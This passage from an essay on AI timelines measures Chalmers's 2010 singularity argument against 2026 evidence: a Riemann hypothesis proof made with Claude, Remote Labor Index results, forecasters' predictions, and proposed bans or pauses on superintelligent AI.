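Chalmers's bar is the average human, and he measures intelligence by behaviour, so it makes no difference whether a machine understands or feels anything.

By that measure, some of the evidence is striking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification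 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is therefore partly an expert's achievement, but mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, and very few people could have contributed what Claude did.

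The Remote Labor Index tests a broader range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent managed 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model fell short of the professionals on nearly six projects in ten, but an average person who had to take on every project would probably do much worse. The result counts against calling Claude the equal of skilled professionals across the board, but Chalmers set a lower bar than that for human-level AI.

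The question is hard to answer because Chalmers assumed a single scale on which any system has one intelligence value. He admitted that someone might deny such a scale exists. Suppose a test has ten equally important parts, and a machine far outperforms the average person on eight but fails the other two. Its average score is above the human level, but it is not at the human level in every part. Chalmers does not say whether he would judge the machine by its average or by each part. It is also unclear how much to count physical skills that most people have, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

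Chalmers said in June 2026 that AI systems were "at least as good as an average human at all kinds of things". He named mathematics, coding, writing and philosophy, but thought the systems were perhaps not yet as good as the very best people. He did not say that human-level AI had arrived. He also mentioned a chatbot that judges in five-minute conversations took for the human 74 percent of the time, though he expected an expert with two hours to notice differences. Such tests are weak evidence either way, because a machine can reveal itself by knowing too much.

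There is a good case that today's systems meet the 2010 definition for work done at a keyboard. The case is much weaker if the definition covers everything an average person can do. Nothing in this evidence comes close to AI++.

### What Chalmers has said since

Chalmers gave nearly the same date in March 2019, in a public conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett in Brooklyn. *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019) is the transcript. Chalmers said that AI with general human intelligence was "not happening in the next twenty years", which means not before 2039. On whether it would happen this century, he said "Maybe." The first answer is firmer than the "I would be surprised" he wrote in 2010. The second sounds weaker than the probability of over one-half he gave then, though a one-word answer on stage is weak evidence of what he believed.

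In 2019 he also gave an earliest date for superintelligence, which the 2010 paper does not. He thought it possible but "not going to happen in twenty years or fifty years", which puts it after 2069. Anyone who reported in 2019 that Chalmers expected superintelligence to be a long way off would have been right, but that does not make Prinz's reading of the 2010 paper right, because the paper sets only a latest date.

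Chalmers still expected the first step after human-level AI to be short. He told the Brooklyn audience that a program would surpass people at designing AI within "a year or two" of matching them. This is consistent with a long timescale for superintelligence if human-level AI comes late, or if the later step to superintelligence is slow.

By June 2026 his expectations had changed. He told Hayes that as a student he would have said human-level AI might be a hundred years away, but that over the past fifteen years "all this is moving much faster than I and many other people expected". He said people were now seriously asking whether it could happen within five years, but he gave no new date of his own for human-level AI or superintelligence in the interview.

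Chalmers did make a forecast about consciousness. He suspected it was "very likely" that in fifty years, or by about 2076, people would commonly recognise some AI systems as conscious. This isn't a new date for human-level AI, though it could easily be mistaken for one. The 2010 argument concerns only what machines can do, and they could reach AI++ without anyone agreeing that they feel anything. Chalmers also separates the two questions in the interview. He answered "definitely yes" when he asked himself whether AI would eventually match or surpass the best humans at many things, but was only tentatively inclined to think that such systems would be conscious. He said that nobody knows whether present systems are.

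### What forecasters expected in 2026

Few forecasters use Chalmers's three levels, so a comparison has to start from the forecasters' own definitions. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the group's predictions on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his odds at Davos in January, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

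| Forecast | What has to exist | When | Nearest of Chalmers's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch (Hassabis) | AI with human-level cognitive capabilities | 50% by the end of the decade | Human-level AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Between human-level AI and AI+ |
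| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | None, since it covers one occupation |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | AI+ |

None of these milestones is AI++. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, calls both AI Futures milestones "superintelligence", and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. On Chalmers's scale, a machine that beats every human expert has only reached AI+, so a headline that calls such a machine superintelligent describes a different event from the one in his conclusion.

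The AI Futures forecast depends heavily on one piece of evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that figure by November had been below 4 percent. Such a large surprise is a good reason to change the forecast, but they had not worked out why the model had failed, so the new forecast should be treated with care too. Several simpler extrapolations gave them dates for the AI researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz thought they were moving in the right direction but put the chance for 2027 at somewhat under one-half.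 He pointed out that when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate can shift the date a great deal.

The expert panel's median date of 2050 applies only if the milestone comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent. The experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20 percent overall. This roughly fits Chalmers's statement that he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, although the panel's milestone is harder to reach.

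There are signs that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. An Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that experts had been too cautious and superforecasters more so. But forecasters who underestimate progress on the next benchmark can still be right about a distant milestone. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, and that self-improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion.

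### If human-level AI comes early

If human-level AI arrives in 2027, or if today's systems already qualify, Chalmers's first premise would be true, since 2027 is within centuries of 2010. His personal forecast would look worse. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If "surprised" meant a 10 percent chance before 2040, Chalmers would score 0.81, which is very poor. If "somewhere over one-half" meant 55 percent before 2100, he would score about 0.20 on that claim, slightly better than if he had said 50 percent.

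Even if AI arrives early, Pigliucci's sentence "There will soon be AI" would still misreport Chalmers's first premise. The sentence would have turned out to be true, but Chalmers wrote "before long" and explained that it meant centuries.

If human-level AI arrived in 2027, the rest of his argument would be much easier to test, because the limit of decades for AI+ starts at that point. If each step can take up to 50 years, AI+ would have to arrive by 2077 and AI++ by 2127. With 20-year steps, the dates would be 2047 and 2067. If AI++ came only in 2250, it would still meet the overall deadline in the conclusion, but at least one of the two later premises would have failed.

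Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation to support the first premise, so reaching human-level AI through machine learning would leave that argument untested. But it would help the second premise, because he counted machine learning among the methods that people can extend beyond the human level. Going beyond that level would not require the separate breakthrough that would be needed after emulation.

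### Bans and pauses

All of this assumes that nobody stops the work. In 2010 Chalmers listed "active prevention" among the possible defeaters, and by 2026 people with some power to bring it about were proposing it. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, Reason (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. The bill has not become law. The same month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the improvement of AI models. FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?* notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman said much the same later on the day Amodei did. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, discussed a plan for the United States and China to slow down together in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Such an agreement would address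 the worry Chalmers heard at West Point, that a country which held back would be overtaken by a rival.

A ban that kept people from building machines they were able to build would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, so his conclusion would not be false if the ban held for 300 years and no AI++ appeared. A two-year pause in frontier training would hardly affect a limit of centuries, but it could easily make a forecast for 2027 wrong, which is why Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown.

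In 2019, Dennett raised the other kind of defeater, a lack of will. He agreed that conscious, autonomous AI was possible, but compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which we could build but never will because it would cost too much and serve no good purpose. He wanted intelligent tools instead of artificial colleagues. Chalmers doubted that people would stop at tools. Tesla's navigation software at first only showed drivers a route, then gained a button that let the car follow it, and he expected armies and financial firms to have even stronger reasons to remove people from the process. AI agents now carry out whole freelance projects, which suggests that Chalmers was right about the incentives, but doesn't show that the same incentives would defeat a law.
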